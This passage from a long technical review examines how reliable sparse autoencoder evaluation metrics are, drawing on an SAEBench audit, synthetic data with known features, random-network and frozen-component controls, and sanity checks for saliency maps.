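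These thresholds also depend on the SAE. Chanin repeated the five runs on three other SAEs and reports that the standard deviations differ by up to about a factor of two. This is true for SCR at *N* = 10, but the audit's tables show much larger differences elsewhere. For example, the standard deviation for SCR at *N* = 500 was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. A researcher who needs a firm threshold should reseed the SAEs under comparison.

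### Separating SAEs that differ

Low noise is of little use if every SAE gets the same score. To test whether scores differ between SAEs, Chanin trained four different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at intervals during training. Two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest latents across a batch of text. One kept an average of 50 latents per token and the other kept 100. The other two were Matryoshka SAEs with the same averages. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation several times, first from a small group of latents and then from larger ones, which tends to put general concepts in the first group.

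The signal-to-noise ratio compares the differences between SAEs with the random movement within each training run, so a ratio of 1 means the two are the same size. The numerator is the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores. For the denominator, Chanin fits a smooth curve to each SAE's scores over training, subtracts it, and takes the standard deviation of what remains. If four SAEs averaged 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 and their scores typically moved by 0.005 around the curve, the ratio would be about 5.

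Mean squared error (MSE), which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original, had a ratio of 14.2. The ratio was between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, depending on *k*, and 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing at *k* = 1. Automated interpretation had a ratio of only 1.8. Its reseed noise was 0.5% of its average score, but the four SAEs got similar scores, so there was too little signal.

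*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) offers independent evidence that the ratio of signal to noise matters more than either part. It examines when a benchmark's ranking of small language models predicts its ranking of larger models trained on the same data. It uses a slightly different ratio, with the gap between the best and worst models as the signal. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted how well the rankings would carry over, but the ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79.

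A high ratio still does not show that a metric measures the right thing. An SAE allowed 100 latents per token can reconstruct activations more accurately than one limited to 50, so the design of this test almost guaranteed a large difference in MSE. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that reconstruction metrics separate SAEs best in the audit, but that they measure how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations, not whether it found the right features.

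### Variant, training seed or snapshot

Researchers more often compare SAEs that differ in one setting. For this harder test, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many group sizes each training step used. Each variant had three training runs with different seeds, and each run supplied nine snapshots after a warm-up, for 108 scores per metric.

The variance of those scores has three sources:

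- *V*_variant is the variance among the four variants' average scores, which is the signal;
- *V*_seed is the variance among the three runs of the same variant, averaged over variants;
- *V*_snapshot is the variance among the nine snapshots of the same run, averaged over runs.

The variant share is *V*_variant divided by the sum of all three. It is slightly above zero even when the scores are pure noise, so Chanin simulated 5,000 sets of random scores with the same structure. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a share above 0.20, so Chanin used 0.20 as the threshold for a clear signal.

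Only 7 of 34 metrics cleared it. Four were basic measurements from the suite: MSE, two other measures of reconstruction, and the fraction of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes at *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 and RAVEL's disentangle score. The table compares some of the metrics on the two sets of SAEs. Its last column gives the average rank correlation between the orderings of the four variants across the three seeds (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones).

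| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio, different SAEs | Variant share, similar SAEs | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 14.2 | 0.39 | +1.00 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 1 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 0.27 | +0.67 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Automated interpretation | 1.8 | 0.16 | +0.67 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 3.5 to 3.9 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 4.2 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 0.05 | +0.87 |

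(Where the second column gives a range, it covers several settings of the same metric.)

RAVEL's place among the seven is less secure than the others'. The simulation treated every snapshot as independent, but a training seed shifts all the scores in a run together. For RAVEL, seeds accounted for 26% of the variance and variants for 25%. A standard analysis of variance, which compares variants with seeds, gives *F* = 3 × 0.25 / 0.26 ≈ 2.9, below the 4.07 needed for significance at the 5% level. Both sae-probes settings pass the same test easily.

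Sparse probing at *k* = 1 shows why training seeds matter. Its ratio of 4.2 on the four different SAEs looked respectable, but Chanin had trained each of those SAEs only once, so the ratio could not include variation between training runs. On the similar SAEs, seeds accounted for 71% of the metric's variance, and each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Each seed also produced a different winner on eight other metrics, including SCR and TPP at *N* = 10. These changes show the risk of relying on a single run, but they add no further evidence against the metrics, because picking winners at random would give three different winners on about 13 of the 34 metrics.

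Score variation between training seeds can reflect real differences as well as measurement error, because two runs with different seeds produce different SAEs, and one may be better. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that about 8% of an SAE's features still depended on the seed after 10 billion tokens of training. The minimum reliable difference is therefore enough for comparing two particular SAEs, but a claim that one design is better than another requires several training runs of each.

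The signal may also be missing because the four variants are equally good. They ranked in the same order on reconstruction in all three seeds, but nobody knows whether their features also differ in quality. The test therefore shows that most SAEBench metrics cannot guide a choice among these variants, but it does not show that the metrics are too insensitive.

Agreement between metrics also fell sharply when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 on the four different SAEs but 0.08 on the similar ones. Some disagreement is expected, because Karvonen and colleagues chose the metrics to capture different aspects of quality. That explanation is weaker for two versions of the same metric, yet sparse probing at *k* = 1 and *k* = 10 ranked the similar SAEs in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4. With only four SAEs, though, a single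 swap in the ranking changes the correlation considerably.

### Scores that fall as training proceeds

The snapshots allow a simpler check, because a quality metric should normally improve as an SAE trains. Most metrics did, but SCR and TPP often fell. With 50 or more latents switched off, both fell on all four SAEs. At *N* = 10, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens measured, that is about 0.09 and 0.05, more than the minimum reliable difference of 0.031. SCR also fell on these two SAEs at *N* = 20, the setting Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results.

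A falling score may reflect a real decline in the SAE, because training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and an SAE could improve at that while getting worse at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues describe one way this can happen, called feature absorption. An SAE with one latent for "pig" and another for "mammal" can use one fewer active latent by leaving "mammal" off whenever "pig" is on, which makes the "mammal" latent harder to interpret. Telling whether the metric is wrong or the SAE got worse requires data with known features, which real language models don't provide.

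### Artificial data with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built such data. Instead of running a language model, their software generates artificial activations from 16,384 features, each of which is a known direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation is a weighted sum of the features that happen to be active, plus a constant:

*a* = Σ *c_i* *d_i* + *b*

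Here *d_i* is the direction of feature *i*, *c_i* is its strength (zero for most features), and *b* is the constant. About 34 features are active at a time. There are far more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap slightly, as researchers believe they do in language models. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Most belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

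An SAE trains on the activations without access to the true features. Two scores then compare its latents with those features. The direction score (GT-MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, using the pairing with the closest overall match, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the paired directions. The firing score (GT-F1) measures how well each latent's activity coincides with that of its best-matching feature. It combines precision *P*, the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, with recall *R*, the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active, as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Both scores equal 1 for a perfect SAE.

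Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because real SAEs are probably also too small to represent everything in a language model. For comparison, Chanin constructed a perfect SAE from the 4,096 most common features.

The next step was to recreate the SAEBench tasks with artificial features in place of concepts such as French or nurse. A sparse-probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. As a negative control, some tasks used rare features for which the SAEs presumably had no latent. Automated interpretation and RAVEL cannot run on this data because they need real text or a real language model.

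The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the direction score across the 35 trained SAEs. A good metric should have a value that is high in the first column and near zero in the second.

| Metric | Common features | Rare features (negative control) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 16 | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
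| TPP, *N* = 500 | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | +0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

### Where the scores and the truth part ways

Sparse probing tracked the truth reasonably well, but its scores saturated near the maximum, as scores on ordinary AI benchmarks can. With *k* = 16 and tasks about single features, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, while their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When the tasks were made harder by combining two or three features in each, the correlation at *k* = 16 rose from 0.49 to 0.87. A tie near the maximum score is therefore a reason to try harder tasks or a smaller *k* before concluding that the SAEs are equally good.

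TPP failed in a different way. At *N* = 10, its scores were unrelated to the direction score. At every setting, they tracked the direction score better on the rare features, where they should not have tracked it at all. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to how an SAE mixes common and rare features.

The evidence on SCR is more mixed. With *N* = 10 latents switched off, its correlation of 0.65 was among the better results, but the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more switched off, better SAEs tended to score worse. A likely reason, which the audit does not test, is that a perfect SAE has a single latent for the unwanted feature. Switching off that latent would be enough, and switching off nine more could only remove information that the classifier needs. A worse SAE spreads the unwanted feature over several latents, so switching off ten removes less of that information.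 If this is right, SCR penalises an SAE for isolating the feature in one latent, which the metric should reward, and the penalty grows with *N*. This could also explain why SCR falls during training.

Chanin also argues that SCR's results depend on details that should not matter. Changing the classifier's batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.54 (with the perfect and damaged SAEs included). On three modified versions of the artificial data, the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin considers this range too wide to be chance, but each version had only five trained SAEs, which makes a rank correlation very imprecise. Sparse probing's correlation also dropped to 0.00 on one of the three versions, but Chanin attributes this to an irregular relationship between sparsity and the direction score and does not count it as a failure. The perfect SAE's low rank is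 stronger evidence against SCR than these comparisons.

The artificial data also exposed a problem with reconstruction, the measurement that separated real SAEs best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, reconstructed activations more accurately than any other design but did poorly on both truth scores. When the features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed activations even better but matched the true features even less. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations poorly but had the best truth scores. Ranking these designs by MSE would give a clear, repeatable order that was nearly the reverse of the correct one.

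### A broken SAE with normal scores

In another test, Chanin broke a real SAE by shuffling its decoder directions. An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active, and its decoder gives each latent a direction for rebuilding the activation. After the shuffle, every latent is still active at the right times but has the wrong direction, so the SAE no longer describes the model correctly. Chanin scored the original and shuffled versions three times each, on a smaller set of tasks than usual.

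| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The first three metrics did not detect the damage because they use only the encoder. They can show that a latent is active when French text appears, but not that its decoder direction is related to French. Any two SAEs with the same encoder will get the same scores on these metrics, however different their decoders are.

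RAVEL and SCR clearly detected the fault. The audit also counts TPP as a success, but TPP was so noisy that its drop of 0.042 falls just short of the roughly 0.048 that the three-run formula requires. So SCR, one of the two metrics that Chanin advises against, is among the few that respond to a broken decoder. Researchers who drop it need another test of the decoder. Reconstruction error would catch this fault, since an SAE with shuffled directions cannot reconstruct its inputs accurately.

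An SAE with random weights did worse than the original on all six metrics, but it still scored 0.74 on both probing metrics and 0.69 on automated interpretation. Such scores can be mistaken for those of a weak but useful SAE. For automated interpretation, a judge that answered "no" to every passage would be right on about 10 of 14, or 71%.

### How far the audit's results carry

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence is strongest for TPP at small *N*, whose scores were extremely noisy and unrelated to the truth, and for SCR at large *N*, where better SAEs got lower scores. The evidence is weaker for SCR at *N* = 10. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* still used both metrics in November 2026, with *N* from 2 to 100.

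The sae-probes metric did best overall, which Chanin attributes to its larger number of tasks and its tuned regularisation. The audit compares 113 datasets with 5, but the older metric draws 35 tasks from its five datasets, so it is fairer to compare 113 tasks with 35. If tasks contributed independent noise, that increase would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.8. At *k* = 1 the standard deviation was about nine times smaller, so the number of tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nobody has yet tested the extra tasks and the tuned regularisation separately.

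All the separation tests used one language model, Gemma-2-2B. The four different SAEs had one training run each, and for the similar SAEs, three runs per variant is the minimum for splitting the variance. The noise measurements are broader, covering four SAEs from three model families, but RAVEL ran only on the two SAEs for Gemma.

The larger uncertainty is whether results on artificial data apply to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that they do, because their data reproduces several patterns from real SAEs. For example, ordinary probes trained with the correct labels recognised the artificial features better than any SAE, with an average firing score of 0.97 against about 0.88, and such probes also beat SAEs on real models. But part of this argument is circular. One of the reproduced patterns is that Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench, and their lead there comes partly from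 SCR and TPP, the metrics that the audit rejects.

Every feature in the artificial data is also a single direction, which may not be true of some concepts in real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess how many features to include and how strongly to correlate them. Failing under these simple conditions removes a main reason to trust a metric, but a metric that passes may still fail on a real model. Automated interpretation and RAVEL have not passed even this test, because the audit could not compare them with the truth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the audit still recommends them.

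## Controls that ought to score badly

The audit could not check automated interpretation against the truth. A negative control is a weaker test, but it works on any model. Researchers remove whatever the metric should detect and check whether the score falls.

When a control that ought to score badly still scores well, researchers usually conclude that the metric measures something other than what they claimed. This assumes that the control contains none of what the metric is meant to measure. If some remains, part of the score is warranted and the metric may be working correctly, so researchers need to know what they left in the control before they can interpret its score.

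### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and compared their scores with those of SAEs trained on ordinary models. They released the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. For ICLR 2026 they retitled it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, attributing the problem to the metrics instead of the method.

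The test models came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues used five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at "step 0", with the weights it had before training began;
- a re-randomised model, with new random weights that match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output;
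- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of a token's embedding every time the token appears.

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The main metric was fuzzing, a form of automated interpretation in which a judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides, from a latent's description, whether those tokens are the ones that activate it. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE and reported the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

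On the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The paper graphs the averages but also lists some individual scores, which were between 0.63 and 0.99 for sixteen latents from the trained model and between 0.46 and 0.57 for five from the early layers of the noise control. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on reconstruction metrics. On two of the smaller models, SAEs trained on ten times as much text gave similar results.

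Interpretation scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained a much smaller SAE, with twice as many latents as dimensions and only four active at a time. It was clearly worse than the standard SAE at reconstructing activations, but its interpretation scores were similar.

Some settings did show a difference between trained and random models. Random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as models grew. This trend is less certain, because Heap and colleagues repeated the measurements with several random seeds only on the smallest model. They also cite a 2023 result from Bricken and colleagues, in which interpretation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and earlier work on models trained on chess games, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure when the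 weights were trained. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas most words and topics are.

### What a random network passes on

One reply to this result is that a random network still receives real text, and its activations may keep much of that text's structure. If so, an SAE that finds this structure deserves a good score.

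Heap and colleagues show why this is plausible. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few active features plus noise, *x = Dz + ε*, where *z* lists the features' strengths (mostly zero) and the columns of *D* are their directions. A layer that multiplies the input by a random matrix *W* produces

*Wx = (WD)z + Wε*

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed, so an SAE could still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data with 512 sparse features through a random two-layer network. SAEs could still reconstruct the output with few active latents, but they could do almost as well when the input was Gaussian noise with no sparse features. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result.

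An even simpler explanation for language models is that the identity of the current token can survive into late layers, even if the embeddings are random. Each token has a fixed embedding, and each layer adds its output to the running total instead of replacing it. The latents the paper prints fit this explanation. In the step-0 model, one latent is active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". A judge who knows that a latent responds to "papers" can easily pick out the right tokens. The noise control breaks the link between a token and its vector, and its scores fell to chance even though the rest of the network was trained.

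The reply therefore justifies the score but not the conclusion researchers often draw from it. Fuzzing measures whether a description predicts when a latent is active, and the description of the "papers" latent does. A high average score does not show that the SAE found anything the model learned, because the words in the text are enough to produce one.

### Measuring abstractness

Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract latents, so they added a simple measure of how many different tokens activate each one. They take the passages that activate a latent most strongly and calculate *p_t*, the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*. The measure is the entropy of these shares:

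*H* = −Σ *p_t* log *p_t*

A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8.

In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, which suggests that their latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. But high entropy is not good in itself, since the noise control had the highest entropy and its latents were impossible to describe. The trained model was different because it had a group of latents with both high entropy and high interpretation scores. Each of these latents responded to many tokens, but a single description still covered those tokens.

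Latents with higher entropy tended to get lower interpretation scores in the random models and, more weakly, in the trained model. Of the trained latents printed in the paper, the two from the first layer have entropies of at most 0.05 and score 0.96 and 0.97, while the two from layer 28 have entropies above 0.4 and score 0.71 and 0.63. Averaging the scores may therefore favour an SAE with many single-word latents over one with more abstract latents.

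Entropy is a crude measure of abstractness, and Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. A latent that responded to "bank" only in its financial sense would have an entropy of zero, even though recognising that sense requires context. A control that kept the word frequencies and token identities but removed the context would test the claim about abstraction more directly.

### Random parts inside a trained SAE

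Instead of randomising the language model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs on ordinary models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and built three baselines:

- The Frozen Decoder has random decoder directions that never change. Training adjusts only the rest of the SAE.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random directions, but each can move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8. After every training step, the software pulls back any direction that has moved too far.
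- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights that never change. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

If standard metrics reflect what an SAE has learned, these baselines should do much worse than a fully trained SAE. In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines scored slightly lower than the fully trained SAE on automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing facts with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

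The full results are less uniform. The table shows averages over three seeds for a BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents. An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, *k* = 1 | Probing, *k* = 5 | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
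| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the headline editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on both. The gaps are also wider when the probe can use five latents, where even the best baseline scores 0.05 lower than the trained SAE.

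### How random the baselines are

Chanin's test with a shuffled decoder showed that sparse probing and automated interpretation use only the encoder. The Frozen Decoder has a fully trained encoder, so it is a poor control for these two metrics. Its good probing score shows that an encoder can learn useful latents when the decoder directions are random, but not that probing gives high scores to random latents.

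The Frozen Encoder is the fairer test. The trained SAE beat it by 0.083 on probing, a statistically significant difference, and only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation. Both metrics therefore detect some of what the encoder learns. But the Frozen Encoder's probing score of 0.638 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because with 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

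The Frozen Decoder's directions carry some information about the model's activations. For the main results, Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so more of them point where the activations vary most. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is much less constrained than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which still lets it turn by about 37 degrees. A direction that turns this far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can move a random direction a long way towards a real feature.

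Korznikov and colleagues argue that this baseline cannot learn real features. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of its directions could reach a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature. This rules out a close match with an arbitrary feature, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a latent to be useful. They also call the changes during training "vanishingly small", which is hard to reconcile with a turn of 37 degrees.

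Their own tests with stricter limits help show how much the directions' remaining freedom to move matters. The table adds the limiting case, the uniformly drawn Frozen Decoder, whose directions cannot move at all.

| Minimum similarity to start | Possible similarity to a new direction | Explained variance | Probing, *k* = 1 | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
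| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The editing score falls with each tightening of the constraint on the decoder, although Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how stable it is between 0.80 and 0.95. Most of the loss comes at the last step, when the decoder directions can no longer move at all. Small movements of these directions therefore seem to account for much of the editing score. Probing shows no such trend, as expected, since it does not use the decoder.

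The Soft-Frozen result can be interpreted another way. Korznikov and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE's decoder directions also stay fairly close to their random starting points early in training, when reconstruction is already almost as good as it will get. They take this as a sign that SAEs learn few new features. It may equally mean that the Soft-Frozen Decoder resembles an ordinary SAE, which would explain their similar scores. Deciding between these interpretations would require knowing the model's true features.

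### A match or a small difference

A gap of 0.03 could be real or noise. In the probing comparison, 0.721 against 0.692, the standard deviations over three seeds were 0.026 and 0.014, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.026² + 0.014²) / 3) ≈ 0.017. With so few seeds, the 90% interval runs from about −0.01 to +0.07, which is consistent with no difference but also with an advantage of 0.07 for the trained SAE. The editing comparison is just as imprecise, with an interval from about −0.09 to +0.07. Neither result establishes a match within 0.03. The interpretation scores come from a single run on 200 latents, so no comparable interval is possible.

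Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons per metric, covering two SAE designs, three layers in two language models, and five versions of the baselines. The table groups their significance tests by how much freedom the baseline had.

| Baseline | Trained SAE significantly better on probing | Trained SAE significantly better on editing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder or Frozen Encoder | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
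| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The metrics usually separated trained SAEs from baselines with a truly frozen part, but mostly failed to separate them from the baseline that could still learn. The abstract's claim, "Our baselines match fully-trained SAEs", is too strong for the frozen baselines. For the one that could still learn, three seeds are too few to distinguish a match from a small difference.

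Some ties on editing are also uninformative because the scores are near the floor. One Frozen Decoder on Llama-3-8B failed to train, reconstructed nothing and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, yet it still scored 0.485 on editing. An SAE that changes nothing gets about 0.5 on RAVEL because it fails every edit but preserves every other fact. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527, so a baseline on that model had little room to do worse.

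Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design, using several seeds, and reporting the gap on each metric instead of a single pass or fail. These results support that advice. They also show why each baseline should be interpreted separately, since each leaves a different part of the SAE free to learn.

### Good reconstruction with few features found

Korznikov and colleagues support their argument with artificial data in which the features are known. Each activation has 100 dimensions and combines about 20 of 3,200 features. The settings favoured the SAEs, which had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct number of active latents. A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction is at least about 0.8.

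In the more realistic version, some features are thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 43%.

The two figures are compatible because the SAEs recovered the common features. In Korznikov and colleagues' distribution, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all appearances, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing nearly every rare feature. A user looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour could learn little from the reconstruction score about whether the SAE had missed it.

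When all features were equally common, the contrast was sharper. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 but still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter limit on active latents. That gap is surprisingly large for designs that differ mainly in whether they apply the limit to each activation or across a batch, so training details may also matter. On the SynthSAEBench data, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features worst of the four designs, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs matched them best. The two teams used different dictionary sizes and somewhat different scores. Despite the different rankings, both studies support the general point about reconstruction.

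### Metrics that pass and metrics that fail

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues applied negative controls to several metrics at once. They compared SAEs trained on the activations of image models with an untrained SAE and with random activations. They used photographs that people had labelled with details such as the breast pattern of a bird or the objects in a street scene.

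They proposed two metrics. MATCHScore looks for up to three latents that together are active on the images with a given label, and measures the agreement with F1, the combination of precision and recall used for the firing score. TAPAScore then tests those latents on pairs of images that differ in one respect. If an image generator changes a bird's breast from solid to spotted, the latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second.

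The other three metrics came from earlier work. The table gives the results for SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

| Metric | What it measures | Untrained SAE | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Agreement between latents and human labels | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Response of matched latents to an edited image | Near zero | Near zero |
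| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little change | Little change |
| FMS | How well latents predict labelled attributes | Little change on birds, lower on scenes | Little change on birds, lower on scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay close together | Higher than trained | Lower |

The untrained SAE scored higher on CKNNA than the trained ones, probably because random weights tend to preserve the distances between activations, while training an SAE to use few latents distorts them. If so, CKNNA measures what its designers intended, but not interpretability. The MS and FMS results also need some caution, because both metrics describe individual latents. Klotz and colleagues averaged them over the whole SAE, which they acknowledge is not the intended use.

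An untrained SAE still got a MATCHScore above zero, and its score rose with the number of latents because a larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size:

ΔMATCHScore = MATCHScore − MATCHScore of the untrained SAE

In a hypothetical example, a trained SAE scores 0.50 and its untrained counterpart scores 0.30, so subtracting the control's score gives a corrected score of 0.20. A larger SAE scores 0.55 trained and 0.40 untrained, for a corrected score of 0.15. The larger SAE therefore ranks higher before the correction and lower after it. This correction is more useful than a pass or fail when the control's score depends on the size of the SAE.

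The two new metrics passed the controls but still disagreed. On the bird images, larger TopK SAEs had better MATCHScores but much worse TAPAScores. Across SAEs on the street scenes and other everyday images, the correlation between the two metrics was close to zero or negative, depending on the matching rule. A metric that distinguishes a trained SAE from an untrained one can therefore still be unreliable for choosing between two trained SAEs.

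The untrained SAE also tests a narrower claim than Heap and colleagues' random networks. It can show that training the SAE improved the score, but not that the image model learned the concepts, because an SAE trained on a random image model might also find latents that match colours or textures. Testing that second claim requires randomising the image model.

### The randomisation test for saliency maps

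Researchers had already argued over the same questions about saliency maps, the kind of pixel ranking that ROAR tested on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that a map should change when the classifier does. They randomised a trained network's weights one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

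Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test of randomizing the network's weights, but guided backpropagation failed. This method calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which is one of the negative controls in ROAR.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. When they ignored the signs of the pixel scores, the maps still looked similar after randomisation. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

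Adebayo and colleagues explained how a random network can produce a plausible saliency map. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The units all behave alike in a uniform region, but the pattern changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map whatever the weights are. They acknowledged that random networks contain useful structure and that a method may reveal something about a network's architecture even if its output doesn't depend on what the network learned.

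### Objections to the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the outcome depends on the task. Each image in MNIST contains only a handwritten digit. A correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. Similar maps would then be weak evidence about the method.

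They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network had to use a specific part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, the maps from both guided backpropagation and plain gradients differed clearly between trained and random networks and highlighted the right region.

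These tasks also work as positive controls, because Yona and Greenfeld knew what a good map should highlight. Their results show that guided backpropagation is not independent of the model in general. But they tested only two methods and judged the maps mainly by eye, so they did not show that the two are equally good. They concluded that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate methods once researchers choose the task carefully.

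Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The randomisation test ranked guided backpropagation below plain gradients, but they had noticed that guided backpropagation did better on an occlusion test, which blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of them had helped to develop, also did better than plain gradients on the occlusion test.

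The first objection concerns the similarity measure. SSIM, a standard measure of similarity between images, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

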